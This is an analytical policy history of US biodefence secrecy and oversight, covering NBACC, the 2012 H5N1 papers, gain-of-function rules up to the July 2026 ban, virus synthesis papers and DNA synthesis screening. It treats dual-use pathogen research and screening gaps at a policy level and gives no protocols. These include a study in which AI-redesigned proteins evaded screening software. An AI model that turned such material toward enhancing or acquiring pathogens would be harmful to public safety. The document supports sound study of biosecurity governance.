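Officials replied that defenders can't wait for an attack to learn what an agent does. But Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the DHS office for this work, said NBACC would not make organisms more dangerous just to answer "what-if" questions. The laboratory might have to evaluate the threat if validated information indicated that someone else had done so and that American defences might not cope. This policy is narrower than the plan in the 2004 slides, but outsiders have to trust officials to decide what counts as validated, because the evidence will often be secret.

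Secrecy also gives officials time to fix a weakness before others learn about it. When NBACC finds a weakness that another department can fix, it tells that department without publishing the finding. In one case, the department revised an ordinary technical standard without explaining why. This argument for secrecy is strong when officials fix the weakness quickly, but it becomes less convincing the longer the weakness remains, because outside scientists might have suggested a remedy.

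Since August 2005, DHS has required every relevant project to pass a treaty compliance check before it is funded, and again if the work changes significantly. The project leader writes a summary and answers 22 questions about the work's purpose, agents and equipment. Seven of the questions come from draft criteria for risky dual-use research by the NSABB, a government advisory board. Lawyers and analysts outside the research team then sort projects into three categories. Senior officials on the Compliance Review Group get a short written summary of projects that raise no concern, hear a briefing on those that might look suspicious, and must approve the most sensitive ones.

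By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so it can't have spent long on most of them, and the staff work beforehand matters more. Ten years later DHS officials told GAO that the process had led them to change or delay some projects and had encouraged scientists to propose narrower ones. This is some evidence that the reviews have an effect, though it comes from DHS itself.

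Critics objected in 2007 that everyone involved worked for DHS, and some wanted the White House or several agencies to share responsibility for the reviews. The Bush administration set up an interagency review group in the middle of that year, but the document creating it was not for public release, and Okutani could learn little about who sat on the group or how it worked. Battelle set up its own scientific council and kept its members' names private. The council could raise concerns but had no authority to recommend changes. The NSABB, the most public body in the field, had no power to review classified research.

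With all this, the government knows much more about its own research than it did in the 1990s, when even White House staff missed some projects, but foreign governments get little reassurance. Tucker proposed that the United States list every biodefence project, including secret ones, in its yearly treaty declarations and leave out technical details that could help an attacker. He also wanted formal joint research with allies. Neither proposal would let outside scientists check a result, but other states could at least notice if a project they knew about was missing from the list.

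### Money and status in 2025 and 2026

Battelle's subsidiary later won a second contract to run NBACC, worth up to $480.6 million over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*. If DHS spends the full amount, that averages about $48 million a year, roughly six times the 2016 budget for threat characterization studies. The comparison is rough because the contract also covers forensics, but it suggests that staffing such a laboratory and keeping it safe costs far more than the experiments that produce its threat estimates.

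Congress's spending agreement for fiscal year 2026 still provided up to $21.84 million for the FBI's role in the forensic half, according to *Budget Brief*, a summary of that year's appropriations. That money is for examining evidence, so it doesn't show how much DHS now spends on studying what biological agents could do as weapons.

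## The dispute over publishing pathogen enhancement research, 2001 to 2026

Unlike NBACC's staff, many of the scientists who study what makes a pathogen dangerous work in universities and hospitals and expect to publish. Under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, officials should either classify such work or leave it unrestricted. Neither option suited a few papers that looked both useful to doctors and dangerous if misused, so scientists, editors and officials spent about ten years looking for a third. The most serious attempt, a plan to publish two influenza papers with key data removed, failed in 2012. Since then the US government has mostly tried to control which experiments it funds.

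### From mousepox to an advisory board

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists published a paper reporting that they had unintentionally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people, more lethal. No law or journal policy covered how to handle such a result. Other scientists then asked whether someone could apply the same idea to a human disease.

The anthrax letters later in 2001 made the question more urgent. In February 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists issued a joint statement, which several leading journals printed. They accepted that the potential harm of publishing a paper might occasionally outweigh the benefit, and that an editor should then ask for changes or reject the paper. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These commitments conflict when the details needed to reproduce the work could also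 help an attacker.

In 2004 the National Research Council proposed a more formal review system in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the panel. The panel identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, both before they began and before publication. It wanted scientists and their institutions to do most of the reviewing, with a national board to advise them.

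The US health department announced that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the same year. Its members could give advice but could not stop anyone from publishing. In September 2005 they reviewed papers on the rebuilt 1918 influenza virus and concluded that scientists should communicate the work openly, according to the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative* (2012). The system's ability to withhold research therefore went untested for its first six years or so.

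### The H5N1 papers

The harder case came in the autumn of 2011, after Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to Nature and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one to Science. NIH had funded the research. H5N1 mainly infects birds, but both papers described altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people.

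Until then, nobody was sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the experiments confirmed it could, and that the virus therefore posed a pandemic threat. That conclusion is assessment knowledge. A health ministry can use it to decide how much vaccine to stockpile without learning how either team did the work.

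The board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the data that would let someone repeat the experiments or make the viruses another way. It had never given such advice before. The editors agreed to consider it, but only if there was a way to share the full papers with the influenza researchers and health officials who needed them. The US government began work on a secure channel for people with suitable credentials.

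In January 2012, 36 leading influenza researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in research on how H5N1 spreads, which they later extended. The following month, the World Health Organization held a technical meeting on the two studies and who should have access to them. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified several points. The participants preferred to delay publication and then release both papers in full, contrary to the American board's advice.

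Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned both authors and consulted health officials, journal editors, and influenza and security experts. They saw unpublished data on the virus's spread in the field, and national security officials gave them a classified briefing. This time they voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. Both papers were published within about three months.

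### Eighteen people with the same evidence

The 12 members in the majority thought that neither revised paper would help anyone misuse the research in the near term, and that the viruses described were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six in the minority interpreted Fouchier's results differently and thought his paper would immediately and directly help someone misuse the research. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

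Members on both sides had read the complete manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard the secret briefing, so lack of access can't explain their disagreement. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity later conceded that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Judging how dangerous a paper is can be as hard for people with all the information as for outsiders who may lack some of it.

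The reasons so many members changed their minds between the two reviews are less clear. New facts explain at least some of the shift. One of the authors had clarified how his virus behaved in ferrets, and recent field data suggested that knowing about specific genetic changes could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. But the members also learned at the March meeting that officials still had no secure channel. The journals had required one before they would print redacted papers, so the realistic choice was now probably between full publication and none. Outsiders do not know whether the classified briefing changed anyone's vote.

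### Why redaction failed

The immediate cause was the lack of a channel for sharing sensitive science with people who had a legitimate need for it. Four months after the first recommendation, officials could tell the board only that they were still exploring the idea. The board called such a channel "essential" and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Its November 2012 report left the channel's design to further discussion among governments, publishers and scientists.

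Officials probably struggled for several reasons. The people with the best use for the H5N1 data included health officials in countries where the virus was circulating, and few of them would have held the American clearance that the existing need-to-know system requires. Someone would have had to decide which of them qualified and what would happen if a recipient passed the data on. An agency that held the full papers without classifying them might also have faced a Freedom of Information request.

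Withholding the data also carried a diplomatic risk. Preparing for pandemic influenza depends on countries sharing information about the viruses they find. The majority on the board feared that other governments would think the United States was holding back information useful to public health and would cooperate less in return. The redaction, though meant to reduce risk, could then have delayed the detection of a natural outbreak.

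The timing made these problems worse, because the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity saw the papers only after the research was finished and the authors, editors and reviewers knew the results. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so a skilled laboratory could have learned even from a redacted paper that the result was achievable. The board concluded that scientists and their funders should address such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print.

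Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials treated his paper as an export under European rules on goods and knowledge with civil and military uses, and told him to get a licence before sending the revised version to Science. He argued that his work fell under the exemption for basic research but applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question. The United States had paid for the research but could only give advice about the paper. The Netherlands claimed the power to stop it, but because it granted the licence, it never tested how well a refusal would have worked.

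In its November report the board tried to describe the sort of H5N1 research that might still justify holding something back. It gave four signs:

- the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm;
- the harm could come soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- a misuser would need little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

The board left open whether a study had to show all four. The fourth depends on how much tacit knowledge the work requires, which specialists still dispute. The third suggests delaying a paper until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, an option that gets less attention than redaction. Delay doesn't require anyone to build a channel, but it works only if the authors wait and rival teams don't publish first.

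### Benefits, misuse and accidents

Supporters of publication made three main arguments. Scientists can check a result only if they know how it was obtained, so readers of a redacted paper have to take the finding on trust. Health officials could compare viruses collected from birds, pigs and people with those in the papers to better judge which strains to worry about. The same knowledge might guide decisions about vaccine stockpiles and which strains to make vaccines against.

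The minority on the board accepted that these benefits might come eventually but doubted they would come soon. A virus in nature may not evolve along the path a laboratory selected, so health officials who concentrate on the published changes could miss the ones that matter. This is a serious objection to the surveillance argument, and the majority conceded that validating the argument would require more research.

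Anthony Fauci, who then ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, wrote in 2012 that scientists in the field might say, as he had, that the benefits of pathogen enhancement experiments outweighed the risks. He argued that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature, so researchers had to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replied that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the H5N1 work began. He added that virology had never predicted a pandemic, and that a coronavirus caused the next one after the H5N1 papers.

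Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this research. His example proves less than he suggests, because research on H5N1 could improve monitoring of H5N1 even if the next pandemic came from something else. His complaint about the missing analysis is stronger, because the board twice weighed the risks of publishing, but only after the experiments were over.

The public debate often failed to distinguish the danger that someone might copy the work to cause harm from the danger that the virus might escape from the laboratory that made it. Redaction addresses only the first, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory that publishes nothing, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. The board found that both H5N1 teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, but added that a virus with greatly altered properties might need different rules.

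Refusing to fund an experiment reduces both dangers, provided nobody else funds it. It also eliminates any benefit, and nobody learns how large that benefit would have been, whereas a redacted paper still reports its conclusion.

### From papers to grants

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. The policy required agencies to look for risks in research they were funding or considering funding. A second policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for part of this work.

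In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a framework for reviewing research on potential pandemic pathogens, known as P3CO, replaced it. Agencies were supposed to flag grant applications for work that might create a pandemic virus, and could then deny funding or require extra safety measures. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), of The New York Times, traced the framework back to the controversy over the bird flu experiments.

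Critics objected that the reviews took place largely in secret and ignored research that the US government didn't fund. The secrecy matters a great deal to an outside assessor. Readers of a redacted paper at least know that the result exists and that something is missing, but when reviewers reject a grant application in secret, the public may never learn that anyone proposed the experiment or why officials thought it too dangerous. Controlling grants therefore meant that fewer results were withheld, but it also created a new body of secret knowledge, the reviewers' reasons.

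The NSABB proposed wider oversight in January 2023. One critic wanted the White House to go further and set up an independent agency. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, by contrast, thought the proposals were vague enough to cover the kind of research that led to the Ebola vaccine. She told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that the plan could create "a huge oversight burden" that the government lacked the technical capacity to handle.

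The policy that followed in May 2024 covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than that proposal, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. It came closer to satisfying both camps than any earlier policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a longtime critic of lax oversight, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. He was most disappointed that the government would not publish details of the risky research it evaluated, telling Zimmer and Mueller (2024), "The transparency is far from transparent." That July, he and two Johns Hopkins specialists publicly backed the policy, which was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

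That same month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", the term US policy has used since. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts again complained of vague wording that could cover fairly safe studies with large potential benefits, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

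### The policy of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in countries "of concern", or research abroad by institutions or individuals on the government's lists.

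The ban covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes cover making a biological agent more harmful, harder to prevent, treat or detect, or better able to spread or infect new hosts, as well as bringing back an agent that no longer exists. They apply to any biological agent. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Scientists could check that list quickly, but the new test requires them to predict an experiment's effects on society.

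The harmful consequences can include an information hazard, so reviewers may now consider the danger of what a project would reveal as well as the danger of the organism it would create. Officials can therefore weigh the risks of publication when they decide whether to fund the work, and no longer have to wait for a manuscript.

Research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes may still get federal money, but only after a new independent body reviews it. The scientist and an institutional committee first assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent the work from becoming dangerous. The independent body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A violation can cost an institution its current funding and up to five years' eligibility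 for federal life sciences money.

Journals are under no such obligation. Under the policy, editors "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts describing potentially dangerous work, and publishers should consider setting up procedures for it. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that came with their funding. Editors still make the decision about a finished paper, as they did in 2003.

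Institutions have less freedom than journals. They must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research, and a project's risk plan can include controls on how its members share information. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* states that the policy is not intended to impede publication. A cautious university may find it hard to protect national security without impeding publication, because nobody has defined which unclassified results would compromise national security.

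Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The exemption covers software that designs new forms of biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the resulting organism in a laboratory. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government did not ban AI in hazardous projects.

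The exemption is easier to justify if laboratory work, rather than design, is the main obstacle to causing harm, because a design alone can't infect anyone. The government has in effect taken that position in the dispute over tacit knowledge, though the existence of the monitoring group suggests that officials aren't entirely sure of it.

### Secret advice on open research

In 2012 the NSABB heard one classified briefing about two papers. Under the U.S. Government policy, the review body must give intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies and the State Department a chance to share information that might inform its assessments, so secret evidence can bear on any proposal it considers.

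This should improve some decisions. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign military is interested in a line of research that looks harmless to the university scientist proposing it. But a scientist who loses a grant for that reason may never learn why, and can't point out mistakes in evidence they haven't seen. The body has to report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, so the most informative cases could be the least explained. It also has to provide the names of its members.

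The policy also applies inside government, including to scientists at contractor-run government laboratories such as NBACC. Some threat characterization would presumably need review or fall under the ban, although the policy allows developing countermeasures against bioterrorism. Officials can ask for a review within 30 days if potentially dangerous work is critical to national security. The policy has no separate procedure for classified projects, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether secret and open research face the same standard.

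The government has so far mainly asked for information about privately funded research. Once a year, an institution that takes federal life sciences money must tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others pay for. Agencies will treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the government will know more than the public about this research. Institutions that take no federal money do not have to report, though officials "strongly" encourage them to set up similar oversight. According to the policy's first footnote, a complete ban on dangerous gain-of-function research would need further legislation.

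### Objections, and the wait for guidance

Scientists objected within days. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) argued that the definitions were broad, the penalties high, and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. That distinction determines whether a project faces a review or a ban, but it depends on phrases such as "substantial risk" and "could potentially result", which two careful reviewers could easily apply differently to the same proposal. The NSABB split 12 to 6 over finished papers whose data every member could see, whereas reviewers of a grant application have to guess what the data will be.

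Some people who wanted tighter rules were uneasy too. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said officials might implement the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall was harsher and thought its authors meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Both spoke to Reardon for *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The two had roughly agreed about the previous policy in 2024, so the government lost some agreement that had been hard to reach when it started again.

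Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. But he saw the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Practitioners quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) were mostly critical. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members, but Vangie Dennis, another consultant, welcomed the emphasis on oversight and transparency.

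The gap is real in at least one respect, because the earlier system left much of the reviewing to agencies that also wanted to fund the work. A single outside body might be more consistent. It might also be more open, depending on how much it includes in its annual reports, but it has not published one yet.

Much also depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy gave them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to tell research institutions how to comply. Elsewhere it gave them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the shorter period.

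There was no clear public sign of the guidance by 4 December 2026. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated the day of the first deadline, summarises the policy without mentioning any guidance, but this is weak evidence that none had been issued, since an agency may have published something with little notice. The delay affects scientists because NIH is keeping every project it has flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until its own requirements are in place, and some of those projects may turn out to be acceptable under the new rules.

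## Virus synthesis and public genome databases, 2002 to 2026

For most of the twentieth century, a government could keep a dangerous virus from outsiders by guarding the freezers that held it. Since smallpox was eradicated, for example, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially kept live samples of the virus.

Published genomes weaken controls on access to virus samples. A genome is the complete sequence of an organism's genetic letters, and companies now make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. DiEuliis (2017) explained in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that someone might therefore be able to work from freely available sequence data instead of a sample. That person would still need considerable skill, and would not have a weapon even after making the virus. But assessors can no longer assume that a group without access to a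 sample cannot obtain a virus.

Three teams showed this in public, in 2002, 2005 and 2018. Each time the argument was about whether they should have published.

### Poliovirus, 2002

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in Science that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of DNA screening with this paper.

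The paper went through ordinary peer review but no separate security review, because no advisory board for such papers existed yet. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for the work, so officials could have considered classifying it under the 1985 directive, but they allowed its publication.

Craig Venter, a leader in genome sequencing, called the paper inflammatory and without scientific justification. Some virologists said it merely confirmed what specialists had expected for years. In Congress, Representative Dave Weldon and several colleagues introduced a resolution criticising the journal's publisher for printing what they considered a blueprint for terrorists.

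These complaints are in tension. If every specialist already knew that the work was possible, a capable attacker learned little from the paper. Officials did learn something from it, though, because many of them still thought that an eradicated virus was gone for good.

Wimmer's own defence was similar. He said that he had wanted to show that the danger was real, and that countries should consider it when deciding whether to stop vaccinating against polio. This point is assessment knowledge, and he could have made it by argument alone, though it is hard to say whether health ministries would have listened without an experiment.

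### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

In October 2005 a group led by Jeffery Taubenberger, of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, completed the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, with a paper in Nature. At the same time, Terrence Tumpey of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and colleagues including Taubenberger reported in Science that they had rebuilt the virus.

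Both lead scientists worked for the US government, which therefore had a stronger claim to control over this paper than over almost any other disputed biology paper. Officials asked the newly formed NSABB for advice shortly before publication instead of classifying the research, and the board favoured openness. Donald Kennedy, then Science's editor, said afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

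The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy made the best-known criticism in The New York Times that month. They called publication of the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb design, unlike the genome, has no medical use. Other critics worried more about the virus escaping from the laboratory than about terrorists.

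The researchers answered that they needed to learn why the 1918 virus had been so deadly to recognise the next pandemic strain and develop drugs and vaccines against it. They also pointed out that people now had some immunity from related strains, and that modern medicines offered protection that was unavailable in 1918. A full estimate of the publication's risk would therefore have to include the world's defences as well as the properties of the virus.

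### Horsepox, 2018

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman of the American company Tonix, published the third paper in PLOS ONE in January 2018. They had made horsepox, a virus not known to cause serious disease in people. Horsepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised the question of whether limiting smallpox to two official stocks still mattered much.

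The work received more review than the earlier papers, but the review was scattered. Evans consulted Canadian regulators and described the project to a World Health Organization committee in late 2016. The committee noted in its report that the regulators might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. Science rejected the paper, saying it didn't offer enough new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review. PLOS ONE sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

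Tonix had paid for the research and hoped to use it to develop a smallpox vaccine. The disputes had begun sixteen years earlier over work that the US government had funded and could have closed, but it had no direct control over this privately funded Canadian project.

Critics including Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University argued that the paper made a return of smallpox more likely. They also doubted its medical justification because safer smallpox vaccines already existed, including one that Canada had approved in 2013. The authors replied that a better vaccine was still worth having and that progress since the polio paper had made their result predictable. Evans thought governments had to accept that such work was possible and plan accordingly.

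The critics are more convincing about the vaccine, because a modest improvement on an approved product is a weak reason to take a risk with smallpox. Evans has a stronger case on predictability, but a predictable result can still save an imitator time, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much time this one saved.

### Why the databases stayed open

After the poliovirus paper and the anthrax letters, the US government asked the National Research Council whether public genome databases should remain open. The council's committee, led by the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, published *Seeking Security* in 2004. The report recommended that scientists and the public keep rapid, unrestricted access to genome data, including data on dangerous pathogens.

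The committee had practical reasons for this. Databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their contents daily, and users everywhere have downloaded copies. An American restriction would have burdened American scientists without removing the data from circulation. Deciding what to restrict would also have been hard. Dangerous microbes share much of their genetic material with harmless ones, so a rule broad enough to cover the relevant data would also have covered a good deal of ordinary biology.

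The committee's other reasons concerned the benefits of open access. Scientists use pathogen genomes to design vaccines and diagnostic tests and to trace outbreaks to their source. Public access also lets outsiders find and report errors in the sequences. The committee judged that openness made the world better prepared for both natural epidemics and deliberate attacks. It wanted scientists and security officials to keep talking so that they could revisit the policy if circumstances changed.

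The argument about copies still holds up. Agencies faced the same difficulty, on a smaller scale, when they tried to withdraw documents after 2001. The committee also relied partly on the view that a raw sequence revealed little about how an organism causes disease. That view was fair in 2004 but is less secure now that AI models can find patterns across very many sequences.

Unlike open-access genome databases, GISAID requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. It began as an influenza database in 2008 and later became the main collection of coronavirus genomes. The rules are mainly meant to ensure that countries and laboratories that share data get credit, which encourages them to share quickly. GISAID has also had bitter disputes over who may use which data, including one in 2023 in which it briefly suspended the access of scientists studying the origin of COVID-19. Registration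 can work at a very large scale, but it requires someone to decide who has broken the rules.

### From the data to the orders

If the sequences were to stay public, the obvious place for a check was the companies that made DNA to order. A supplier can see what a customer has ordered and refuse to make it, without restricting what anyone reads.

Companies began checking DNA orders before any government told them to. Epstein and colleagues report that private bodies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and describe the American system as a series of reactions by government and industry. *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, an article in The Scientist, reports that one prompt came in 2006, when a Guardian reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by post. It adds that getting the parts is only one step in a difficult task, so the purchase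 was better evidence of lax sales than of an imminent weapon.

To screen an order, the supplier compares it with sequences linked to pathogens or toxins and checks who the customer is. If the comparison raises a concern, staff look into the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, adopted common standards in 2009, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its own guidance that November and received 22 responses. The final version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), made recommendations that suppliers did not have to follow.

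Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* defended this voluntary approach, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change while the technology moves quickly. It called instead for industry standards that governments would encourage and coordinate internationally. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) still only made recommendations, but extended them to everyone involved, including the makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

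The cost of screening was the main weakness of the voluntary system. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks cost money, delay some sales and occasionally mean refusing one, so a competitor that skips them may win the business. He calls the system "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it. His company would gain if less careful rivals had to bear the same costs, though this doesn't invalidate his point about the incentive.

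The federal government first used its own spending to change that incentive. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out of President Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

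Suppliers then spent many months unsure what they would have to do. A further stage of the old framework, due on 13 October 2026, required them to begin looking for sequences that are dangerous because of their function, whether or not they resemble something on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had still not issued their promised guidance.

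### The 2025 study and its tiers of access

By then, AI had given suppliers reason to worry about screening by resemblance. In October 2025, Science published a study led by Microsoft researchers with partners in the screening industry. They set out to test whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software would miss, and to fix the software if so.

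Some redesigned sequences got past the screening software in computer-based tests, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that any of these designs would be dangerous in reality, and screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The study is therefore good evidence that the software needs regular testing and repair, but much weaker evidence about how close anyone is to an AI-designed toxin.

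The team followed a practice from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair before they publish. At first the finding was privately withheld, and only the researchers, the companies and a few officials knew about it. The team published the general result in a preprint in December 2024, ten months before the paper in Science.

The published paper gives the general result and leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to that material and sorts it into tiers by how harmful misuse could be. Scientists who want it must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and those IBBIS approves sign an agreement on use. Microsoft provided money to keep the arrangement going. The arrangement also allows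 IBBIS to release material that is no longer sensitive, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This is roughly what the NSABB wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2012 but could not get. It was easier this time because only a small group of screening specialists needed the data, whereas the influenza data mattered to health officials in many countries. No government had to work out how the scheme fitted its secrecy laws. The authors also made the arrangement themselves before publication, so Science could examine a working channel when it accepted the paper.

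Tiered access still requires readers to trust IBBIS to judge applicants fairly. The scheme is also new. A journal has accepted the arrangement, but showing that it admits the right people and keeps out the wrong ones would take some years and preferably an independent review.

### The rule of November 2026

Pressure for a binding rule grew during 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with Nobel laureates, security specialists and DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' signatures are the most significant because they, unlike the AI companies, would have to do the work.

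On 5 November the White House issued the *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also called NSTM-6. It comes from the same executive order as the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, and it arrived 15 months after the order's deadline. The fullest account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at that non-profit group. They describe these main duties:

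- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions.
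- NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by posing as a difficult customer would.

The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. A violation can immediately end a scientist's funding and make them ineligible for federal money for up to five years. It can also count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance may also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

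The 2024 framework had already made such a purchasing requirement a condition of funding, although *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Science's report, calls the new requirement the first of its kind. The main change is that NIST will now test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the earlier framework. Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

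The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It says that agencies should encourage suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder, but he too regretted its limited reach. He hoped that suppliers would find it simpler to apply one standard to all their customers. A company that sells mainly to universities probably will, but one with no federally funded customers has much less reason to do so.

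NIST may also lack the money to carry out its duties, which depend on available funding, and Endy pointed out that the agency has a lot to do in little time. A future president could rewrite the policy, since it rests on executive authority alone.

Congress could fix the scope and the permanence together. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January. The bill would have the commerce secretary require gene synthesis companies to carry out screening, whoever their customers are. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. California has considered its own bill. Gammack supports it in spirit but fears it could lead to a patchwork of state rules.

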